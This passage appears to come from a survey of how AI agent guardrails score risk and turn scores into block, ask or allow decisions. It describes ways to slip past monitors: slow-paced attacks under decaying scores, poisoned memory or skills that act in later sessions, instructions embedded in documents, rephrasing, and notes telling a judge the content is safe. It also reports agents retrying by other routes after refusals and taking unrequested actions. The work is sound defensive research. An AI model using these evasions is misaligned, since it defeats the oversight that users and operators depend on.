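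Li notes that PRISM's protection against slow attacks depends on the expiry time and the attacker's pacing. For example, suppose the decaying sum uses a λ of 0.8 and an alarm level of 0.9. Three consecutive steps at 0.4 bring the total to 0.98 and trigger the alarm. If the attacker instead puts four steps at 0 between suspicious steps, the total never exceeds 0.6, however long the attack continues.

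Without decay, the spaced-out attack would trigger the alarm at its third suspicious step, but a harmless session whose steps score 0.02 each would also trigger it after 45 steps. With decay, that session's total never exceeds 0.1. Faster decay clears old false alarms sooner, but it also lets a patient attacker start again sooner. If decay is too slow, long harmless sessions look like attacks. CUSUM has the same trade-off in its baseline, k. A higher k clears the total faster but misses any attack whose steps all score below it.

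Whether the score decays with time or with the number of steps also matters. Time-based decay removes evidence while an agent sits idle overnight, even if nothing has made the session safer. Step-based decay keeps the evidence overnight, but a burst of routine file searches can clear it within seconds.

### Attacks that continue in a later session

PRISM deletes a session's score when the session ends. According to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), existing guardrails normally start each session from zero. An attacker can exploit this by leaving something in one session that takes effect in a later one.

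*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 77 attacks spread across sessions. A malicious user first plants something that persists, such as a false entry in the agent's memory or a poisoned skill (an add-on with instructions and code). In a later session, a harmless-looking request triggers it. Experts wrote 31 of the attacks, and an attack agent generated the other 46 from the benchmark's direct attacks.

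The slow attacks ended in an unsafe outcome between 24.7% and 74.0% of the time, depending on the model, and more than half the time for seven of the 12 models. The average was about 51%, compared with 35% for the benchmark's ordinary direct attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with a slightly lower rate on the slow attacks than on the direct ones. It also judged all the results, including its own.

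Li, Wang and colleagues then added three existing runtime defences to five of the models. On average, 57% of slow attacks had unsafe outcomes without a defence, compared with 57% with ClawKeeper, 59% with SecureClaw and 52% with Shield. The percentages suggest that this test used only the 31 expert-written attacks, in which case a single attack would change a model's rate by about three points. The experiment compares complete defences, so it doesn't show whether a session score with a longer memory would have done better.

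An attack can carry over into a later session even after the conversation is cleared. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks in which one skill leaves a file that another skill uses in a later session. The attacks succeeded in 64.7% of runs, and resetting the conversation history did not necessarily remove the files' influence. In *MemHarmBench* (2026), the original attack text is also absent from the session in which the harm occurs, so a scorer running in that session can detect the attack only from the stored memory or the agent's actions.

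A system could keep one risk score per user across all sessions, but this would make the trade-off harsher, because months of honest work produce many small false alarms. It could instead attach the score to whatever the agent saves. A file written during a suspicious session would keep that session's score until someone reviewed it, and any later session that opened the file would start from that score. Unrelated sessions would start from zero, but the system would have to record the origin of every file and memory entry the agent uses.

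## Whether a score can be read as a probability

Some of the methods above treat a score as a probability. CUSUM requires accurate log-odds, and calculating an expected loss requires an accurate probability of harm. Both depend on calibration, which is how closely scores match observed frequencies.

A scorer can be calibrated without being useful. If 10% of emails are attacks, a scorer that gives every email a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate attacks from harmless emails.

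### A reliability table

To check calibration, researchers sort items into bins by score, then compare each bin's average score with the share of its items that were attacks. The counts below are invented and describe a test on 1,000 emails, 100 of them attacks.

| Score | Emails | Attacks | Average score | Share that are attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 800 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
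| 0.33 to 0.67 | 120 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.67 | 80 | 52 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

This scorer overstates the risk in every bin. Emails in the top bin score 0.90 on average, but only 65% of them are attacks. Expected calibration error (ECE), which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning, is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

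ECE = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.066

Most studies use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. The number of bins affects the result, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a wide bin, while a narrow bin may hold too few items for a reliable frequency.

Studies also differ in what they compare, so their ECE figures are not always comparable. Some compare the risk score with the share of attacks, as in the table. Others compare the scorer's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label was right. Under the second definition, scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both count as 95% confidence and fall into the same bin, where their errors can cancel.

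### Three ways to recalibrate a scorer

A developer can improve calibration without retraining the scorer, by passing its scores through a correction fitted to labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds z of each score by a constant T:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. Values of T above 1 pull every score towards 0.5, which suits a scorer that is too confident in both directions. The low scores of the scorer in the table are already too high, and a T above 1 would raise them further.

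Platt scaling adds a shift, so it can also lower or raise all the scores together:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

With a = 0.8 and b = −1.2, the three average scores in the table become 0.03, 0.20 and 0.64, close to the observed shares of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.65.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits a series of steps that never go down as the original score rises, so it can correct errors of almost any shape. But each step depends only on the examples near it, so it can also fit noise when the sample is small.

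All three methods need labelled examples of attacks and harmless items that the scorer wasn't trained on and that resemble the inputs it will score in use. Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, so they can work with fairly few examples. Isotonic regression usually needs many more.

None of the three methods makes a scorer better at separating attacks from harmless items. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive a) keep items in the same order, and isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties. If a developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless items, an order-preserving correction moves the threshold along with the scores, so the scorer flags the same items as before. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) suggests poor calibration as a reason why scorers that rank well still miss many attacks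 under a strict limit on false positives, but an order-preserving correction would not reduce those misses when the threshold is set this way.

### NEXUS and its 60 calibration cases

Hossain and colleagues calibrated the learned score in NEXUS, their checker for agents' plans, on 60 of its 300 training plans. On the 128 test plans, Platt scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.085 to 0.013, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.012. They chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression was more likely to overfit 60 cases, which is a sensible reason, but they also wrongly state that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE.

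The test is too small to support a figure as precise as 0.013. The 15 bins hold fewer than nine plans each on average. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated scorer an ECE of about 0.1.

The calibration results also conflict with a detection result for the same score. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, the calibrated score caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans, so the other 64 scored below 0.70. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, where an unsafe plan counts as 1 and a safe one as 0. Each of the 64 missed plans adds at least 0.3², or 0.09, to the total, so the average over all 128 plans must be at least 64 × 0.09 / 128 = 0.045, but Hossain and colleagues report 0.041.

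Even if the figures were right, they would apply only to sets of plans with a similar share of unsafe ones. About 80% of the test plans are unsafe, so a calibrated score of 0.8 means that a plan looks as dangerous as the average test plan. If only 1% of an agent's real plans were unsafe and the scorer separated safe from unsafe plans equally well, a plan that scored 0.8 would be unsafe about 1% of the time.

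### Guard models since 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets of harmful prompts and responses. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) among the models was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

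On prompts containing jailbreaks, the WildGuard model had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of that ECE, because an F1 that high means at most about 13% of the predictions were wrong. The rest must come from correct predictions made with too little confidence.

Temperature scaling helped most with responses. For prompts, Liu and colleagues got better results from contextual calibration. This method estimates a model's bias from its output on an input with no content, so it needs no labelled examples.

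Newer guard models have improved on these figures, partly by changing what the model learns to predict. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-Guard to fill in hidden words of a text given the label "safe" or "unsafe". The score depends on which label makes the actual words more likely. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE on harmful content was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard ranked the same content slightly better.

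In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on frequencies instead of labels. They stopped a model partway through a response, sampled 16 continuations, and used the share that were unsafe as the training target. If four of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.25. The guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 71.9% lower than that of the best alternative. Part of this advantage arises because many of the alternatives were built to label text, not to forecast how an unfinished response would end.

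Calibration on unfamiliar data is harder. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to estimate the probability that a guard's decision is correct. They used 13 datasets and always tested on one left out of training. The best estimates had an AUROC of 0.78 but an ECE of 0.206, so they ranked decisions usefully but were off from the true frequencies by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the estimates as probabilities.

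### A threshold carried over to other attacks

Many developers only compare a score with a threshold and never use it as a probability. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested what happens when a developer sets that threshold on one kind of text and then leaves it unchanged. For ProtectAI's encoder and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless direct prompts. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI's encoder, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. Only about four harmless prompts scored above each threshold, so a few unusual prompts could have moved it considerably.

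Biswas then applied the same thresholds to jailbreaks and to instructions embedded in emails and tables. The embedded instructions come from BIPIA, a public collection of indirect injections. Sixty insert harmful content such as scams, and the other 150 change the model's task, for example by making it answer in emoji, another language or an encoded form.

| | ProtectAI's encoder | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
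|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Embedded harmful content missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Embedded task changes missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts with attack-like words flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% |

All three scorers caught most jailbreaks but missed most embedded task changes. Some of those task changes fall outside what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect, since a request to answer in emoji need not contain an explicit override. The change of data also isn't the only cause of the misses, since the scorers missed more than half of the attacks even on the direct prompts used to set the thresholds.

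The missed attacks received scores close to zero. Biswas measures this with "severity", the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks, and finds values between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout. The low thresholds explain much of this. If the threshold is 0.004, every missed attack scores below 0.004, so severity must exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and points out that the misses typically scored well below the threshold. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, however, missed embedded attacks averaged about 0.002, only half the threshold. Anyone who read these scores as probabilities would still wrongly conclude that an attack was almost impossible.

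### How rare misses disappear from ECE

On the documents with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard 2 looks well calibrated when attacks and harmless documents are pooled (ECE 0.062), but not on the attacks alone (0.907). The correct answer for every attack is 1, so an error of 0.907 means the attacks scored about 0.09 on average.

Biswas explains the difference with a short proof. If a scorer gives m attacks a score near zero in a test with N items, those attacks can add at most m/N to the pooled ECE. As harmless items become more numerous, m/N shrinks towards zero, while the error on the attacks stays the same. Suppose a scorer gives 0.001 to everything, and 10 items are attacks:

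| Harmless items | Share that are attacks | Pooled ECE | Error on attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.999 |
| 990 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.999 |
| 9,990 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

The scorer is equally useless in all three rows, but its ECE falls to zero. The same effect appears in the study's data. The harmful-content test had 60 attacks among 838 items, so a scorer that always gave 0 would have an ECE of 60/838, or 0.072. Prompt Guard 2's ECE was only slightly better, at 0.062. With 150 task changes among 928 items, the scorer that always gave 0 would have an ECE of 0.162, and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 had 0.159.

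The argument is therefore correct, but the error on attacks alone does not measure only calibration either. In the last row of the table, a score of 0.001 is the right probability for every item, because one item in a thousand is an attack. The error on attacks is still 0.999 because the scorer cannot separate attacks from harmless items.

A scorer can also have a large error on attacks and still catch most of them. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of the attacks with harmful content despite its error of 0.907, because most of their scores, though low, were still above its threshold. A developer choosing a scorer can learn more from the miss rate and false-positive rate at the intended threshold than from either error.

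### Poor ranking and misplaced thresholds

A scorer may miss attacks because it ranks them below harmless items or because its threshold is too high. To find out which, Biswas reset each encoder's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents.

Raising the thresholds increased the misses. The larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate rose from 22% to 68% on harmful content and from 69% to 96% on task changes. ProtectAI's encoder scored some harmless documents so high that its threshold had to be set to the maximum, where it missed 98% of harmful content and 99% of task changes. The original thresholds had caught more attacks only because they also flagged far more than 1% of harmless documents. On task changes, the AUROC of the three encoders ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, so no threshold would have worked well.

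A language model used as a judge had a different problem, because its threshold was much stricter on documents than on prompts. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, whether each text contained an injection, and set its threshold on direct prompts in the same way. On task changes, it had an AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks. It also flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks.

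How many more is unclear, because Biswas didn't report a reset threshold for the judge. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection when false positives must be rare. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge on a different mix of attacks. The judge had an AUROC of 0.897 but caught only 8.4% of the attacks when limited to 1% false positives.

A developer can fix a misplaced threshold using a sample of harmless documents from the system where the scorer will run, but fixing poor ranking requires a different scorer or better training.

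Unlike the encoders, the judge was also more likely to miss attacks that included a message to the judge saying the content was safe. When Biswas added this message to about 210 attacks, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate fell from 56% to 4%, probably because the message resembled the wording of a typical attack.

### Wording, context and embedded instructions

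To find out what the encoders respond to, Biswas separately varied whether an instruction had harmful or harmless wording and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. The table gives the average scores for the two larger encoders.

| Instruction | ProtectAI's encoder, alone | ProtectAI's encoder, in a document | Prompt Guard 2, alone | Prompt Guard 2, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful wording | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
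| Harmless wording | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

A scorer that detects indirect injections should give higher scores in the document columns, but neither encoder did so to any useful degree. Biswas concludes that the encoders respond more to harmful content than to the presence of an instruction.

The results for Prompt Guard 2 support this conclusion, since harmful wording raised its average score from almost zero to about 0.1. ProtectAI's encoder fits it less well, because it scored harmless wording higher than harmful wording when the instruction stood alone, and its main weakness was that the surrounding document lowered the score.

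A further test ruled out length as the cause. Biswas surrounded the same harmless-looking instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary text or meaningless filler. ProtectAI's encoder gave them an average score of 0.007 with ordinary text and 0.600 with filler. This is a serious problem for an agent that reads email, because most injected instructions would sit in ordinary text. Both weaknesses apply in the invoice example, because the false account number has harmless wording and appears in a normal invoice.

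### Whether the missed attacks work

Biswas ran the 210 embedded attacks against two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 3-billion-parameter version, with no defence other than the scorer. About 41% worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. Attacks that a scorer missed worked about as often as those it caught. ProtectAI's encoder and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

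However, the attacks that worked varied widely in how much harm they did. The most successful type made the model replace words with emoji, which shows that an outsider can redirect the model but does little damage by itself. None of the attacks made an agent misuse a tool.

In another test, a language model rephrased 91 of the attacks to make them look harmless. The miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the share of attacks that worked on the smaller target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. For ProtectAI's encoder, the miss rate rose from 64.8% to 86.8%, and 19.8% of the rephrased attacks worked.

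Biswas emphasises that after rephrasing, about one attack in six got past the scorer and still worked. But in the full set of original attacks, 23% got past the larger Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same target model. Rephrasing every attack seems to have lowered the attacker's overall success rate, even though the scorer caught almost none of the rephrased attacks. An attacker who rephrased only the attacks that the scorer caught could do better, and Biswas notes that a stronger rewriting method would probably have preserved more of the attacks' effect.

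The study has one author, and its results for embedded attacks depend on 60 and 150 examples from a single collection. The injected instruction was always at the end of the document. Most inputs were only a sentence or two long, with a median of 19 tokens, so the results may differ for full-length emails. The finding that the scorers rank embedded task changes poorly is the best supported, because it holds for all three encoders and doesn't depend on one choice of threshold.

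### Temperature scaling on a larger test

Lan and colleagues at eBay tried to correct such scores with temperature scaling. They fitted it on 2,000 labelled examples and tested it on 47,611 others, 88% of them attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.571 and the Brier score from 0.817 to 0.439.

At a threshold of 0.5, the scorer missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks both before and after temperature scaling, because scaling never moves a score across 0.5. It only made the missed attacks' scores less extreme, raising their average from 0.011 to 0.287.

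That 93% miss rate is probably too high. BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks, and many of its instructions are as harmless as a request to recommend a book. Biswas removed these harmless categories because a scorer is arguably right to give them low scores, but Lan and colleagues appear to have kept them. The threshold of 0.5 is also more than a hundred times the one Biswas used for the same scorer.

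Scaling reduced the GPT-5.5 judge's log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, from 0.664 to 0.550, but increased its ECE from 0.221 to 0.269. A developer who checked only one of these measures could misjudge the effect of scaling.

Lan and colleagues also tested Jev, the typed decision model, which its developers trained to give calibrated probabilities. Its ECE was 0.541, slightly better than Prompt Guard 2's after scaling, and its Brier score was almost the same. Lan and colleagues did not adjust Jev's probabilities to the test data, but a customer would also use a model sold as already calibrated without adjusting it. On this data, Jev's scores were far from the observed frequencies.

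## Turning a score into a decision: thresholds, base rates and risk budgets

Commercial text scorers often return a number or a label with no stated probability. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, scores each prompt sent to a customer's AI application from 1 to 99, with lower scores meaning higher risk. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, an injection is highly likely at 1 to 19, moderately likely at 20 to 49, and unlikely at 50 to 99. A developer who reused a rule such as "block at 70 or more" from another scorer would block ordinary prompts and let attacks through.

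Other cloud companies use confidence levels. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the customer chooses whether to flag only high-confidence detections, medium and above, or low and above. Amazon's filters also sort content by confidence, but the customer sets a filter "strength" instead. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* specifies that low strength blocks only high-confidence detections and high strength also blocks low-confidence ones. Microsoft's Prompt Shields return only true or false, so the customer has no score to compare with a threshold.

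All four services can record detections without blocking anything, which lets a customer test a setting before enforcing it. Cloudflare suggests logging prompts that score below 40, reviewing them and then adjusting the threshold. Such a log reveals false alarms, but not attacks that scored 40 or more. Google recommends also testing on a set of known good and bad examples, which can reveal both false alarms and missed attacks.

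### Weighing the two mistakes

If a score is a calibrated probability, a developer can calculate the threshold from the loss from each mistake. Let p be the probability that a call is dangerous, C_false the loss from blocking a harmless call and C_miss the loss from allowing a dangerous one. Correct decisions cause no loss.

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of allowing = p × C_miss

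Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and notes that refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate can be rational. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the rule to alerts in corporate security centres. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

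In the invoice example, a missed fraud costs 1,840 euros. Suppose wrongly blocking the payment costs 10 euros in delay and extra work. The system should then block the payment if the probability of fraud exceeds a threshold of 10/1,850, or 0.54%. Suppose instead that the agent tries to open a non-confidential file. Wrongly blocking the call costs 1 euro of lost time, and allowing a read that an attacker prompted wastes 0.25 euros of computing. The threshold is 1/1.25, or 80%. If a call has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the system should therefore allow it to read this file but not to pay this invoice.

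Calibration errors matter more when the threshold is low. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a constant error in the probability shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If a scorer understates every probability by half a percentage point, the system will allow payments with up to a 1.04% chance of fraud, almost double the intended limit. The same error hardly affects the file read.

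The threshold for asking the user has a different formula, because asking takes time whether or not the call is dangerous. *Act or Escalate?* compares the cost of a person's time with the cost of an error. If confirming the payment costs 0.50 euros of the bookkeeper's time, asking is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 0.50/1,840, or about 0.03%. This assumes that the bookkeeper always catches the fraud. The table compares this case with one in which the bookkeeper catches 60% of frauds and never rejects a legitimate payment.

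| Frauds the bookkeeper catches | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | below 0.03% | 0.03% to 95% | above 95% |
| 60% | below 0.05% | 0.05% to 1.3% | above 1.3% |

The system should hardly ever block a payment outright if the reviewer is perfect, but if the reviewer can make mistakes, blocking is better than asking for review once the risk exceeds about 1%.

### When attacks are rare

Most scorers produce alarms, not calibrated probabilities, so a developer also needs to know how many of the alarms are real. This share, the precision, depends on the base rate π (the share of all calls that are dangerous), the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f:

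precision = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

The table applies Anthropic's published figures for auto mode, a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% miss rate, to a million calls.

| Dangerous calls | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

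The classifier is equally good in every row. An alarm on the invoice payment, which has a threshold of 0.54%, would justify blocking if one call in 1,000 were dangerous, but not if one in 100,000 were.

Reducing false positives improves precision far more than reducing misses does. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, catching every dangerous call would raise precision from 17% to only 20%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% would raise it to about 67%.

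The argument comes from research on intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector flagged all 20, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson cited research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggesting that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

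*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found a similar problem with an agent. A probe on the activations of the open model Qwen3-32B caught 31 of 38 calls that leaked data, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in sessions where the agent refused to leak data. At these rates, if one call in 1,000 were a leak, about 1.5% of flagged calls would be leaks. The paper recommends a stricter threshold for halting an agent. That threshold flagged 0.1% of calls in the refusing sessions, so about 17% of flagged calls would be leaks at the same one-in-1,000 rate, but it caught only 21% of leaks.

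### Cheap responses to uncertain alarms

Low precision is tolerable if each false alarm costs little. With auto mode's published rates and one dangerous call in 100,000, the classifier raises about 480 false alarms for every dangerous call it catches. If each false alarm makes the agent retry, which costs 0.02 euros, the false alarms cost about 10 euros per catch. If each takes 0.50 euros of a person's time, they cost 240 euros per catch, and if each stops a job, which costs 10 euros, they cost 4,800 euros. Only the last total exceeds the 1,840 euros at stake in the invoice.

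A warning is even less disruptive because the agent can continue without a retry, but it doesn't prevent the harmful call. Cloudflare's customers can make a suspicious visitor pass a challenge instead of blocking the prompt. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. An agent system can safely wait for more evidence only while it can still undo the call, and it can rarely undo a payment.

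Retries increase the chance that a dangerous call gets through. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous calls and its errors were independent, at least one of three dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time.

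### How many questions people can answer

Asking the user to approve an action is a useful safeguard only if the user reads the prompt. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts per session they would otherwise have had to answer.

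The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, but no one has established how many questions it takes before people stop paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified.

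Asking people to approve fewer actions does not guarantee that they will make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked about 60% of those seven. When a model handled routine actions and people answered only ten questions, they blocked 54%. The study took about 11 minutes per person, which may be too short to measure fatigue.

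A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off those decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer. Each participant received about 11 questions, and the group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their rules and answers together blocked only 40% of all unrequested actions, a smaller share than in either of the other groups.

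Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending 64% of the actions let through 42%. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding a harmful action among routine ones. The simulation results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not measure in people, but they show how sending more actions to review could make a system less safe.

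### The four responses in NEXUS

NEXUS, the checker for agents' plans, chooses between allowing a plan, asking the user to confirm it, returning it to the agent for revision and blocking it. Its rules label each violation low, medium, high or critical. Hossain and colleagues apply the first of these conditions that fits:

- two or more critical violations: block
- one critical violation: block if the risk score is at least 0.75, otherwise ask the user
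- a high-severity violation: ask the user
- a medium-severity violation: return the plan for revision
- a risk score of at least 0.70: ask the user
- anything else: allow

The learned score mainly determines whether NEXUS blocks a plan or asks the user when the plan has exactly one critical violation. Adding the score raised the share of correct responses on the 128 test plans from 0.367 to 0.641. The whole gain came from 35 plans that NEXUS correctly blocked but the rules alone would have sent to the user. Blocking every plan with exactly one critical violation would have corrected the same 35, though it might have wrongly blocked others.

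NEXUS still chose the wrong response for 46 plans. It correctly identified 39 of these as unsafe but handled them wrongly, and it misjudged whether the other seven were safe. Its thresholds also may not be the best. Thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10 did best on the validation plans, but Hossain and colleagues kept 0.75 and 0.70, which did slightly better on the test plans.

The paper also defines a loss that assigns 0 for allowing a plan, 0.1 for revision, 0.3 for confirmation and 1 for blocking, plus penalties for allowing unsafe plans and interrupting safe ones. Asking the user to confirm an unsafe plan adds less loss than blocking it, so the 35 changes that improved accuracy would increase the loss, although the paper reports that the chosen thresholds minimise it. The formula does not account for users approving unsafe plans by mistake, which the studies above suggest is common.

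On the 200 plans written without the rules' vocabulary, NEXUS never chose revision. Of the 40 plans that needed revision, it sent 25 to the user and let 15 run unchanged. Hossain and colleagues report that NEXUS chose the right response 43.5% of the time, but their table of outcomes gives 97 out of 200, or 48.5%. GPT-4o was right 55.5% of the time. Both systems were much better at separating safe plans from unsafe ones than at choosing the right response.

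### Setting a threshold from a risk budget

A developer who can't estimate the harm from each kind of mistake can instead limit how often it happens. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, uses labelled examples to choose the most permissive threshold that keeps the expected loss within a budget. It works with any score, calibrated or not, because it measures the errors at each threshold directly.

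*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., July 2026) applies the method to the individual arguments of a tool call, which it calls fields. Each field has a role, such as credential, command, content or "target", which specifies where something goes (for example, a recipient or an account number). A field is violated if untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent.

Their scorer compares each value with the untrusted text and with the user's request. The score rises with similarity to the untrusted text and falls with similarity to the request. The system allows a field if its score is at most τ, and each role r gets its own threshold:

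τ_r = the largest τ for which (k_r(τ) + 1) / (n_r + 1) ≤ α_r

Here n_r is the number of labelled fields with that role, k_r(τ) is the number of violated fields that the system would allow at τ, and α_r is the budget. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next field as a violation that the system allows. With 499 labelled fields and a 1% budget, the system can allow at most four violated fields, because (4 + 1)/500 is exactly 1%. If future fields resemble the labelled ones, the expected share of fields that are both violated and allowed is at most 1%.

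### Why each role needs its own budget

A single budget for all fields can hide failures in the few that matter most, because email bodies and other harmless fields keep the average low. In Rahman and colleagues' data, targets make up about 12% of fields, or about 120 in every 1,000. A 1% overall budget permits ten violations per 1,000 fields, and if all ten occur in targets, the violation rate there is about 8%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect injections, a system with a 10% overall budget had only 2.9% violations but let through every attacked target.

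Separate budgets require enough labelled examples of each role. Even if the threshold lets through no violations in the labelled data, the formula gives 1/(n_r + 1), so a 1% budget needs at least 99 fields. Rahman and colleagues' labelled calibration sets contained between 145 and 531 targets, depending on the model, but only 0 to 22 credentials. The lowest budget the method can guarantee with 22 credentials is 1/23, or 4.3%, and it can't guarantee any budget without labelled credentials.

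They therefore combine credentials with targets and commands, which gives them enough examples for a 1% guarantee. None of the credential violations in their tests got through. But the guarantee covers only the group as a whole, so credentials, which are rarer, could still have a much higher violation rate, just as targets can under an overall budget.

How strict the budget is also depends on how common attacks are, because the violation rate's denominator includes harmless fields. In these tests, attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields. If only one target in 1,000 were attacked in normal use, a system that let every attack through would have a violation rate of at most 0.1%, well within a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues describe a version that limits the violation rate among attacked fields only, which avoids this problem but needs enough labelled attacks. That version is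 the better choice for developers who expect attacks to be rare.

### The cost in usefulness

Rahman and colleagues compared defences by replaying recorded runs of six models. They either rejected every flagged call or replaced the flagged value with a trusted one when they had one. The table includes a simplified imitation of PACT, an earlier system that traces where each argument came from.

| Defence | Attacked runs with a high-risk field let through | Tasks completed, flagged calls rejected | Tasks completed, flagged values replaced | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
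|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One budget for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Simplified PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One budget per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

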